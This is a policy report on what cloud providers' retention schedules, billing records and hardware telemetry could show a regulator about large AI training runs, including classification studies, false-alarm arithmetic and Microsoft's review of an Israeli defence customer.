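Billing records are kept longest. When Google takes a payment, it typically keeps the transaction and billing information for at least five years. It cites accounting, disputes, tax and anti-money-laundering rules as reasons. The five-year period clearly covers who paid, how much and when, but it may not cover the hourly usage figures Google used to calculate the charge.

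Under its terms for European customers, AWS may keep several kinds of records after an account is closed: contact details, invoices, correspondence, logs that could help settle a dispute, and records for preventing fraud. AWS also usually keeps the old version when a customer updates or deletes its account details. So if a company changed its name and address halfway through a project, AWS would probably still have both versions on file.

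Microsoft deletes the customer's own data sooner. When a subscription ends, it holds the data for 90 days so that the customer can retrieve it, then deletes it, including backup copies, within another 90 days, unless the law requires or authorises Microsoft to keep it. For Microsoft 365, its office software, Microsoft also keeps user names and users' IP addresses for at most 180 days after the subscription ends. That schedule does not apply to Azure, so it is only a hint of how long Microsoft keeps the same kinds of data there.

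Microsoft generates mostly pseudonymous logs as it runs Azure. Customers cannot correct these logs, because Microsoft believes any change would compromise the historical record, but they can delete entries to meet an individual's privacy request. A regulator could therefore be more confident that the entries it finds are unaltered than that the logs are complete.

### What general law adds

Most of the long retention periods come from laws unrelated to AI. The US tax authority generally expects a business to keep supporting records for three years after it files a return, and for six if it left out more than a quarter of its income. Germany requires companies to keep invoices for eight years. An international provider may find it simplest to keep all its invoices for the longest period that applies to any of them.

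US sanctions rules require companies to keep full records of the transactions they cover for ten years, up from five before March 2025. The US Export Administration Regulations, which control the sale of advanced chips abroad, require companies to keep records for five years from the latest of several events, such as the export itself or a later re-export that the company knows about. Companies may therefore have to keep records for more than five years after the original export. Under the export rule, records include contracts, invoices, notes and correspondence.

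Despite their long retention periods, these laws are of limited help in overseeing AI. The export rule applies to transactions covered by the export regulations, and renting computing time to a domestic customer does not count as exporting a chip. Tax law requires evidence of what a company earned and spent, which the company can supply with signed contracts and paid invoices, without any telemetry. Rules written for AI or for identifying cloud customers set their own retention periods.

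A legal hold can stop deletion. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit in the United States has to preserve relevant evidence, and courts can penalise it for failing to. Holds can be broad. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order covered new outputs until September.

Under the US Stored Communications Act, government investigators can also require a cloud provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek the court order or other legal process needed to see them, and can renew the request for another 90 days. These requests are routine enough that Oracle (2026), one of OpenAI's suppliers, lists them separately in its six-monthly report on law enforcement demands. A preservation request cannot recover records the provider has already deleted, so it is more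 useful the earlier it is made.

### A question asked a year after training began

The table shows which records of a training run would still exist, under the published retention periods, when a regulator asks the developer about the run. In this example, the developer trains a model from 1 January to 31 March and releases it on 30 September, and the regulator asks on 31 December. We assume that nobody asks for the records to be kept longer and that the developer stays a customer throughout, except in the last row.

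| Record | Period | Training ends, 31 March | Release, 30 September | Question, 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and invoices | Years | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| AWS or Azure activity log, default | 90 days | Nearly complete | Gone since late June | Gone |
| Google Cloud administrative logs | 400 days | Complete | Complete | Complete, but the first entries expire in early February |
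| Google Cloud's other logs, default | 30 days | March only | Gone | Gone |
| Most of Google's service data | Up to 180 days | Complete or partly gone | Gone since 27 September at the latest | Gone |
| CloudWatch, one-minute measurements | 15 days | Second half of March | Gone | Gone |
| CloudWatch, hourly measurements | 455 days | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Logs that the customer exported | Customer's choice | Complete | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |
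| Customer's data on Azure, if it left on 31 March | Up to 180 days | Complete | Deleted by about 27 September | Gone |

By the time the regulator asks, the provider can easily prove that the developer rented the hardware and paid for it. The other records it can show depend heavily on the company. A Google Cloud customer's administrative history would be intact, but if an AWS or Azure customer had never changed its settings, its activity log of the run would have stopped being visible six months earlier.

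The release date, when most people first hear about a model, is a poor time to start collecting evidence. Google's ordinary service data from the last day of training could have expired three days before release. A preservation request made on the release date would save the hourly measurements and Google's administrative logs, but not the AWS and Azure logs that had expired in June. The request would also run out on 29 December, so the authority would have to renew it before asking its question.

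Small delays matter too. If the regulator took two months after 31 December to draft a formal demand, more than three weeks of the Google administrative logs would expire in the meantime, starting with the entries from the day the developer set up its cluster. The regulator would do much better if it knew about a large training run while the run was still under way.

If the provider keeps its internal allocation log for as long as its invoices, it could still show on 31 December exactly which machines the developer had on each day. The regulator would have to ask the provider whether it does, because none of the three companies promises customers that it will keep such a log that long.

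### Fraud checks, vendors and resellers

Providers routinely share some of these records with other companies. The exchange of fraud data between companies is the most relevant to oversight. AWS also uses this exchange to reduce credit risk, and its wording on this has not changed since the AWS (2025) notice. Google may share service data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to deal with fraud, security or technical problems. Neither company names the organisations it shares this data with.

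Such exchanges show that competing providers can already share information about a customer when they have a common interest in doing so, but that information is about bad payers and stolen identities. A developer that splits a large training run between two providers and pays both bills on time would give neither a reason to contact the other. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could compare usage while protecting customers' privacy, but they warn that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them could raise antitrust problems.

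Technology companies also exchange warnings about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres, industry bodies that distribute details such as the internet addresses attackers use and the digital fingerprints of their malicious files. A provider might learn through one of these centres that a certain address had attacked another cloud, but it would not learn how many chips a rival's customer had rented, because that has no bearing on defending a network.

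Cloud providers share some customer information with vendors. AWS employs outside companies for tasks such as processing payments, delivering hardware and analysing data, and limits each to the information its task requires. When a Google customer asks for technical support, Google may pass the contents of the support ticket to an outside firm that deals with the customer directly. If the ticket contains a revealing error log, a contractor could read it without access to the cluster.

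Marketing data is less revealing. AWS shares limited personal information with advertising partners, using a cookie or a code derived from an email address in place of a name. An AI regulator would learn almost nothing from a list of these codes. Sellers on the AWS Marketplace, an online shop for software that runs on Amazon's cloud, receive the information they need to handle a customer's subscription or purchase. Google states that it does not sell service data, and Microsoft does not share its cloud customers' data with its services that carry advertising.

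According to Google, a reseller that manages a customer's Google Cloud account may be able to see the account's billing information, activity and usage statistics, and to change its passwords, suspend it or close it. The reseller may also be able to retrieve account information to answer a legal demand. If a developer rents through a reseller, a regulator could therefore approach either the reseller, which is more likely to know the developer personally, or Google, which is more likely to have reliable usage measurements.

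Records can also pass to another company through a sale or acquisition. AWS may include personal information among the assets it transfers when it sells a business, but the promises in any earlier privacy notice still apply. Google promises to notify affected users before their service data comes under a different privacy policy. Specialised cloud companies buy one another, so a developer's records may end up with a different company from the one it signed a contract with.

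### Partners, investors and competitors

Anthropic worries that its suppliers could use what they learn to compete with it. Other businesses had the same worry before the current AI companies existed. Carnegie Endowment's *Commercialization of Customer Data* cites press reports from 2017 that Walmart had told its technology suppliers to leave Amazon's cloud, and that Target was planning to move away from it after Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods. Even usage data without names can show a competitor that a business is growing quickly or preparing something new.

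Carnegie argues that whether customers know about and have a say in providers' use of such data may matter more than whether providers should use it. In its view, most customers have too little bargaining power to influence their providers' practices. A frontier developer has more, because it can take a multi-billion-dollar order elsewhere and negotiate its own confidentiality terms. The public privacy notices offer weaker protection than negotiated terms. AWS may share personal information with Amazon and companies that Amazon controls. Google may combine service data with information from its other products, although only staff and contractors who need the data to process it for Google should have access.

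In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The report examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Each cloud company had invested in its partner. The Commission had used its legal powers a year earlier to demand information from all five companies, so the staff could draw on material the companies had never published.

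The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity, some rights to a share of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The staff were concerned, among other things, that a partnership could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information about the developer that others could not get.

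Usage records show how many chips a customer had, but a provider that helps plan a developer's next cluster, or adapts its own chips to the developer's software, may also learn what the cluster is for. Some of the people best able to explain a training run to a regulator might therefore work in the provider's partnership team rather than its billing department. What they know would be in emails, presentations and meeting notes, which retention schedules for logs don't cover and which a contract may require them to keep secret.

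Heim and colleagues say that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting, since both gain if the developer advances quickly. They call for additional outside scrutiny in such cases and suggest that a whistleblower scheme could help. Amazon and Google may be only a limited check on each other's reporting about Anthropic. Either might be able to contradict a false statement about the developer's total computing power, but each holds records of only its own share, and both are invested in Anthropic's success.

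### Governments

Governments already obtain cloud companies' records, mostly for criminal investigations. The companies regularly publish counts of these requests, and Microsoft counts those about business customers separately from those about individuals. In the second half of 2025, it received 27,412 law enforcement requests about users of consumer services such as Outlook.com and Xbox, according to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. It disclosed account content in about 5% of these cases and only non-content information, such as a subscriber's name, in about 61%. In the rest, it rejected the request or found no data.

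Only 190 requests in the same six months concerned business customers. Microsoft's *Enterprise Disclosures to Law Enforcement* shows that the company had to provide information in 94 of these. It disclosed customers' content in 45 cases and only non-content data, such as basic subscriber details and IP logs, in the other 49. The number of requests has grown slowly since early 2024, but Microsoft now avoids disclosure in a much smaller share of them.

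| Period | Requests about business customers | Rejected, withdrawn, redirected or no data | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January–June 2024 | 166 | 118 (71%) | 48 |
| Microsoft, July–December 2024 | 173 | 107 (62%) | 66 |
| Microsoft, January–June 2025 | 168 | 95 (57%) | 73 |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | 190 | 96 (51%) | 94 |

The remainder nearly doubled in two years. This is weak evidence of a change in what governments want, because there are so few cases that a handful of large investigations could account for much of the rise.

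None of Microsoft's disclosures in the latest period involved content that a business, public body or educational institution had stored on Azure. That is reassuring for a developer worried about its model weights, but the 49 non-content disclosures could include Azure account or usage records, which are what an AI regulator would ask for. Microsoft requires a warrant or its local equivalent for content, but only a subpoena for non-content records. Some agencies can issue a subpoena themselves. Oracle defines this kind, an administrative subpoena, as a written order from a government agency "without prior judicial oversight".

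The business category also covers more than frontier AI, or even cloud computing. Microsoft includes any organisation with an Azure subscription, and any that buys more than 50 "seats" (user licences) for services such as its office software. Many of the 190 requests were probably about an employee's email. The figures show that providers have staff and procedures for answering official demands, but they are very weak evidence of how often anyone has asked what a company did with its GPUs.

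A 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, also lets American investigators demand data that a provider controls even if it is stored abroad. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft gave US law enforcement content that it had stored outside the United States for three foreign business customers, one of them in the European Union or the European Free Trade Association. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* reports that, since the company began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. AWS's count, like Microsoft's statement about Azure, covers only content.

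National security demands are harder to count because US law lets companies publish only ranges, and only after a delay. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported 0–499 foreign intelligence orders for content, affecting 33,500–33,999 accounts, and 0–499 national security letters, affecting 500–999 accounts. The FBI can use these letters to demand basic details such as a subscriber's name, address and length of service. The ranges do not separate businesses from individuals, so readers cannot tell whether any of the accounts belonged to an AI developer.

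Providers usually tell customers when a government demands their data. In its *Data Privacy FAQs*, AWS promises to give customers reasonable notice, unless the law forbids it, before handing their content to a government body, so that they can go to court. Microsoft notifies business customers of any request for their data on similar terms, and first tries to send the authority to the customer. It argues that investigators can nearly always get what they need directly from the customer, as they did before companies moved their data to the cloud.

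Referring requests for data to the customer is sensible when the police want one employee's emails and the employer has no stake in the case. The policy works badly when a regulator needs to check whether the customer has told the truth. If a regulator wanted to verify a developer's account of a training run, the provider would send it back to the developer, which would also learn of the check.

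## What can the records show about an AI training run?

A regulator that obtains a provider's records about a developer will usually want to know how much computing power the developer used and for what. Heim and colleagues treat answering these questions as separate tasks. The first, compute accounting, is estimating how many operations a customer's hardware performed or could have performed. The second, workload classification, is working out what kind of job the hardware was running, such as training a new model or serving a finished one to users. Billing records are enough for rough accounting, but classification needs measurements that a provider may not collect or may delete within weeks.

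### The most a customer could have used

Compute accounting uses the same multiplication as the rough count of a training run's operations:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

The provider's bills and allocation log show how many chips the customer had and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. Utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve, is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Bills don't record utilisation, so anyone working from bills alone has to assume a value, or set it at 100% to get an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate a theoretical compute budget.

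Suppose a customer rents 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. The ceiling is then:

60,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations

At a more realistic utilisation of 34%, the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is still above a training compute threshold of 10²⁶.

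Heim and colleagues say a customer would need roughly this same cluster, 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. The formula gives about 38,000 chips, assuming the 16-bit peak and 90 days without interruption. Their footnote does not give a peak speed, so the source of the difference is unclear. Their figure would be correct for a chip with a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, or for an H100 at about 22% utilisation. A regulator that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss one with 40,000, which could also pass 10²⁶ operations within the 90 days.

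The number format makes an even larger difference. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to process, and an H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers.

| Number format | Peak per H100, operations per second | 60,000 chips for 90 days, full use | The same at 34% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 9.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

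The customer's software determines the format, and the bill does not record it. Nvidia also advertises peaks twice as high as these for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips half of the numbers, so using a sparse peak by mistake would double the answer again.

For a customer near the threshold, whether the provider can rule out a run of that size can depend on the number format. The start-up with 10,000 H100s could have performed at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit numbers, but only about 7.7 × 10²⁵ in 16-bit numbers, too few for a run of 10²⁶. To cross the threshold, it would have needed to reach about 65% of the 8-bit peak, nearly twice the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume. That is unlikely, but the provider could not rule it out from the bill alone.

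A ceiling is most useful when it is low. If everything a customer rented adds up to fewer than 10²⁶ operations, none of the customer's jobs on that provider's machines can have exceeded that number, and nobody needs to find out what the jobs were. A high ceiling doesn't show how the customer divided the operations between jobs, so Heim and colleagues see the theoretical budget mainly as a way to pick out the few customers who could have trained a frontier model.

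They also want providers to estimate how fast a customer could compute, not just its total computation. At 34% utilisation, the 60,000-chip cluster performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would reach 10²⁶ operations in 57 days. If the customer left after 40 days, its total would be only 7 × 10²⁵. The rate would still show that it had rented a cluster suited to a much larger run, which it might have continued with another provider.

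The layout of the network can narrow the estimate further. Chips can work together on one model only if they can exchange data, so a provider that knows which nodes can communicate knows which could have taken part in the same job. Measuring traffic into and out of the cluster can help show whether machines elsewhere were involved.

### Estimates from measured activity

A provider can replace the assumed utilisation with measurements of what the hardware did. Heim and colleagues call the result an empirical compute budget. The most direct source is the performance counters inside each chip, which count events such as executed instructions. The provider may need the manufacturer's software to read them. The provider can also measure how quickly data moves in and out of an accelerator's memory, which helps estimate the number of operations because every calculation needs data. Traffic between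 nodes shows which machines were working together, even if nobody can identify the job.

"Utilisation" has two meanings, and confusing them can cause a serious error. In the formula, it means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that is actually performed. The standard utilisation reading on Nvidia chips measures the share of time the chip was running any program at all. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still perform only a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of AI's demands on power networks, reports that accelerator utilisation during training often approaches 80%. That figure may well describe how busy the chips are. Using it in the formula would raise the estimate for the 60,000-chip cluster from 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to 3.7 × 10²⁶.

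Power draw is a useful measurement because the provider can take it without running software on the customer's machines. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) studied how the power draw of a server with eight H100s depends on the operations it performs. They combined measurements of one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark results from a company that had trained models on one or more similar servers. Even demanding training jobs drew on average no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts. At that level, the 7,500 servers in the 60,000-chip cluster would draw an average of at most about 58 megawatts, compared with their rated total of 76.5.

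Their model predicted power use from operations with an average error of 11.4%, while predictions from rated power alone were wrong by 27–37%. Compute accounting needs the opposite calculation, from power to operations, which would probably be less accurate. A server uses a good deal of electricity even when idle, so its power changes proportionally less than its workload. If idle power made up a quarter of the total, an 11.4% error in power would become an error of about 15% in operations. The calibration would probably also change with the number format and the type of chip. Even so, a 15% error is small compared with the factor of two that an unknown number format introduces into the ceiling.

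On bare-metal machines, the customer runs the software that reads the chip's counters, so the customer could alter the readings it reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters for quantities such as clock cycles. If the hardware authenticated the meters' readings, a regulator could be more confident that they came from the chips it wanted to monitor.

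Even an exact count of the operations on the cluster would give only an upper limit on the number used to train the finished model. During three months of rental, some operations will go into experiments, abandoned runs and work repeated after a crash, and the provider cannot tell from the count which ones these were.

### How a provider could classify a job

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Design covers small experiments with models and data. Training is the long initial period in which a model learns from a large dataset. Enhancement refines the trained model, often with much less data. Deployment, which engineers call inference, is the use of the model. For most compute thresholds, a regulator mainly needs to tell training from inference, because a developer can use the same chips for both.

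The provider has to prepare before it can classify anything. It lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be a short list because providers tend to specialise. It then runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration, records the measurements and uses them to set thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware could pool their examples. After that, the process for a real customer has five steps:

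1. **Hardware filter.** The provider ignores every customer without enough connected accelerators for a frontier training run. In 2024 that meant tens of thousands of them on a fast network. This removes almost all customers.
2. **Declaration.** The provider confirms who the remaining customers are and asks what they intend to use the hardware for.
3. **Measurement.** While the job runs, the provider records features that should distinguish large-scale training: steady use of the accelerators, regular patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the internet.
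4. **Classification.** The classifier compares these measurements with the known examples and estimates what kind of job is running.
5. **Follow-up.** If the result contradicts the declaration, or the classifier is unsure, staff investigate and may ask the customer for an explanation.

Suppose the customer with 60,000 H100s declares that it is only serving a chatbot. The provider would expect constant traffic to and from the internet, and a load that rises and falls with the number of users. If the cluster exchanged almost no data with the outside world for six weeks while its chips worked at a constant rate, the provider would have good reason to ask questions. The explanation might be innocent, such as a company using an existing model to process a huge archive of documents. Classification helps the provider decide which declarations to check, but its staff still have to check them.

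### The early evidence from MIT

Heim and colleagues drew their main experimental evidence that classification was feasible from the MIT SuperCloud, a university computing centre. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues ran 3,430 jobs there on servers with two Nvidia V100 chips each, using ten neural-network architectures that process images, language or graphs. They recorded seven readings for each chip, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power draw, and then tried to identify the type of network from about one minute of data.

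Their best results, from random forests (a method in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer), were 93% accuracy on a minute from the middle of a job and 83% on the first minute. They suggest that the start of a job is less distinctive because many kinds of network begin by loading and preparing data in the same way. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, improved on this by summarising the whole job instead of using one minute of it. They divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the average or the variation of each reading within each window, which raised accuracy to just over 95%.

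The 95% figure has limited relevance to oversight because every labelled job was a training job. The classifiers learned to distinguish types of neural network, and nobody tested whether they could distinguish training from inference. The figure may also be too high. A job on several chips produced several recordings, and Weiss and colleagues do not say whether they kept these together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, a classifier could have been trained on one chip's recording and tested on a nearly identical one from the same job.

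Heim and colleagues had doubts about whether such results would carry over to a commercial provider. Researchers had mostly created the data by running the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than those of real customers. The experiments also covered few hardware configurations and scales. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

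### Experiments on training and inference in 2026

Three studies address the distinction directly, each with measurements taken at a different point. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole facility's electricity supply.

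| Study | Measurement | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from each chip, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs working together | 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly labelled as training or not |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables, 10 million times a second for five seconds | 930 recordings from one H200 chip, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% correctly labelled as training, inference or non-AI |
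| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of the whole facility, 20 times a second for five minutes | Simulated, with 200 traces of each kind per test | At least 96% of training detected, with false alarms in 1% of traces without a main training run |

Training should be detectable in principle because it takes more computation than inference. During inference, when a model is only being used, it passes data through its layers once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each of the model's weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Processing the same amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that a developer can spread the energy used by this extra computation over time but cannot avoid using it without giving up training.

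Their study answers one doubt about the MIT results. Their hardware ranged from a laptop to servers with Nvidia's B200, a much newer chip than the V100. They trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, leaving out each model in turn. On undisguised jobs, it was always right for eight of the nine models and more than 99% accurate for the B200. They also never split data from one run between the training and test sets, which makes their accuracy figure more trustworthy. But they still ran the jobs themselves, and a machine with eight GPUs is tiny compared with a frontier cluster. The classifier also mislabelled about 3% of non-training windows as training, an error rate that would matter a great deal at a provider with many customers.

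The readings are easy to collect and do not reveal the customer's code or data. A cloud provider could use this method most easily where it controls the machine's operating system, as Rahman and Tajdari assume it does on rented hardware. On bare metal, which frontier developers often rent, the readings would be only as trustworthy as the customer's software.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem because the customer's software cannot change what it measures. They found that training was easiest to recognise during the optimiser update, when the chip writes the adjusted weights back to memory. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the rest of the chip has less to do and the power draw dips briefly. Inference never updates the weights, so it lacks this dip. Taking 256 times fewer measurements made little difference, which suggests that cheaper equipment would be good enough.

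However, the experiment had favourable conditions. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp have not shown that the method works when one model is spread across thousands of chips. It would also be inconvenient to deploy, since somebody has to attach the probes inside the servers and protect them from interference. Providers do not normally keep records like these, so a regulator could not obtain them after a training run.

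A meter on the building's supply is much easier to install. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference serves many separate requests that start and finish at different times, so it should not produce a single strong rhythm.

The rhythm is harder to detect because it drifts. Each step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or their network links become congested. Kimpson and colleagues showed that a simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly regular training but only 59% once they added a small drift. Their own method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. Engineers developed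 this kind of tracking for sonar, and physicists have used it to search for gravitational waves.

Because the test is a simulation, the 96% depends on how realistic the simulated data centre is. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier research on the stability of power grids, but they had to build the model of inference themselves, and they tried to make it noisy enough for a fair test. The method detects a regular rhythm, whatever the cause, and they acknowledge that other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it. A measurement at a real facility would be much stronger evidence.

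All three studies also tested operators who tried to disguise their training. The most effective disguises greatly reduced detection, but they usually made the training slower or more expensive.

### Whether ordinary records are detailed enough

The accuracy figures above come from measurements that researchers collected for the purpose. A provider's stored records are usually much coarser. Kimpson and colleagues found that their method needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. One-minute averages, like those AWS keeps for 15 days, would blend about sixty training steps into one number and erase the rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also depends partly on how its readings vary from second to second. To use either method, the provider would have to start collecting more frequent readings before or during the training run.

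Hourly records may still show the general pattern. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training as thousands of accelerators working at or near their rated power for several days to several months, which appears as steady demand on an hourly chart. Demand from inference varies more randomly. An hourly record of a 60,000-chip cluster could therefore show use consistent with a long training run. It would be weak evidence by itself, because a popular chatbot can also keep a cluster busy around the clock.

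Records of network traffic between the chips in a server can show how a customer has divided a model among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this kind of classification would take less than a year to develop, but warns that the patterns may not distinguish training from inference, since large models are split across chips for both. Traffic that leaves the cluster is probably more useful for telling the two apart, because a service with millions of users has to send answers out to them.

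*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using network traffic to check a developer's declaration of what a job is. A device at the edge of the data centre would record the time and a hash of all incoming and outgoing traffic, which is a short code calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would later have to show that the declared work matched the recorded traffic. This could provide much stronger evidence than a classifier's estimate, but the device is only a schematic design so far.

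Some researchers are also looking for ways to measure a chip's activity without trusting its built-in counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses measurements of timing and memory behaviour that change when the chip is doing real work. These measurements give statistical signs that a GPU is active, even if the customer controls both the chip and the computer around it. They could help a regulator test a claim that a cluster was idle, but showing that a chip is training a model is much harder than showing that it is busy.

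The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that classification depends on differences between their computational signatures, which may converge. Reinforcement learning already combines training and inference, because a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. A classifier might reasonably label most of that job as inference, although all of it contributes to training. Models are also becoming more capable by using more computation when they answer, which a rule about training compute does not count. A provider could then classify every job correctly and still struggle to tell a regulator how much of the work was relevant.

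### Microsoft's review of an Israeli defence customer

A case involving data storage and AI services, rather than model training, shows what a provider can learn about a customer's activities from ordinary business records. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone call recordings it had obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance.

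Microsoft had already investigated the military's use of its technology. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no evidence that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. The company added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud services bought from other providers.

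After The Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said Microsoft had not accessed any of the content that the ministry stored on its systems. The company's later *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington and the technical consultants did not access that content either.

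The review found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI. A provider was thus able to learn enough from its own records to act against a large government customer without looking at the customer's data.

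Smith acknowledged that the review also benefited from The Guardian's sources outside Microsoft, who had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Figures for storage in the Netherlands could show where the data was and how much storage the customer was using, but not that the files were recordings of phone calls. Microsoft has not published which records contained the decisive evidence. The storage information could equally have come from usage meters or from emails between staff.

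The first review dealt with broad concerns and found no violation. Microsoft opened the second because the new report contained "additional and precise allegations", and this time the reviewers found supporting evidence. The second review may simply have been more thorough, but it is also easier to find something in a large company's records when someone has said where to look. Specific allegations might help an AI regulator in the same way. If a former employee reported that a developer had trained an undeclared model on a particular cluster in March, the provider could check the allocation log, the bills and its correspondence for those dates. A general request for signs of undeclared training would be much harder to answer.

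Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, much like the follow-up step Heim and colleagues propose. The inquiry had ended by June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), and Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft wrote in its summary that the ministry had apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud provider.

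## When do the records mislead or miss something?

A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about nearly every job it flags. Suppose cloud providers run 10,000 large computing jobs in a year, and 10 of them are training runs that a developer must report. If the classifier is right about 95% of each kind of job, it will flag 9 or 10 of the reportable runs. It will also flag 5% of the other 9,990 jobs, or about 500, so only about one alert in 54 will be correct.

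### Reducing the false alarms

Most alerts are false because reportable runs are so rare, and a somewhat better classifier doesn't change that. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier found 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If those rates held for whole jobs, the provider would still get about 306 false alerts for every 10,000 non-training jobs.

Watching each job for longer helps more. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a day of power readings was enough to detect at least 87% of training runs, even under the most effective disguise they tested, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. Among 10,000 jobs, that would mean about 10 false alerts and 9 correct ones. However, watching for longer only removes temporary errors, so a harmless job whose power use follows the same rhythm as training will still look like training after a full day.

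Heim and colleagues propose starting with a size filter and a declaration by developers, both of which narrow the classifier's task. Suppose the bills alone are enough to rule out 9,800 of the jobs as too small to reach the threshold. The 95% classifier then has only 200 jobs to examine, and its false alerts fall from 500 to about 10. If the developers also declare 8 of the 10 reportable runs, only two are left for the classifier to find.

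| Method | Jobs to classify | Reportable runs among them | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% classifier | 10,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 10,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 306 | 3% |
| 95% classifier after a size filter | 200 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 95% classifier after a size filter and declarations | 192 | 2 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 17% |

The share of correct alerts drops again in the last row because honest developers have already identified themselves. The provider's staff still have only 11 or 12 alerts to investigate, and they can check the customers' declarations. These figures may be optimistic, since the jobs that pass a size filter are also the most likely to resemble frontier training.

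Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, and its user chooses the threshold that triggers an alert. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms. A provider would probably choose a higher one, to avoid accusing its own customers.

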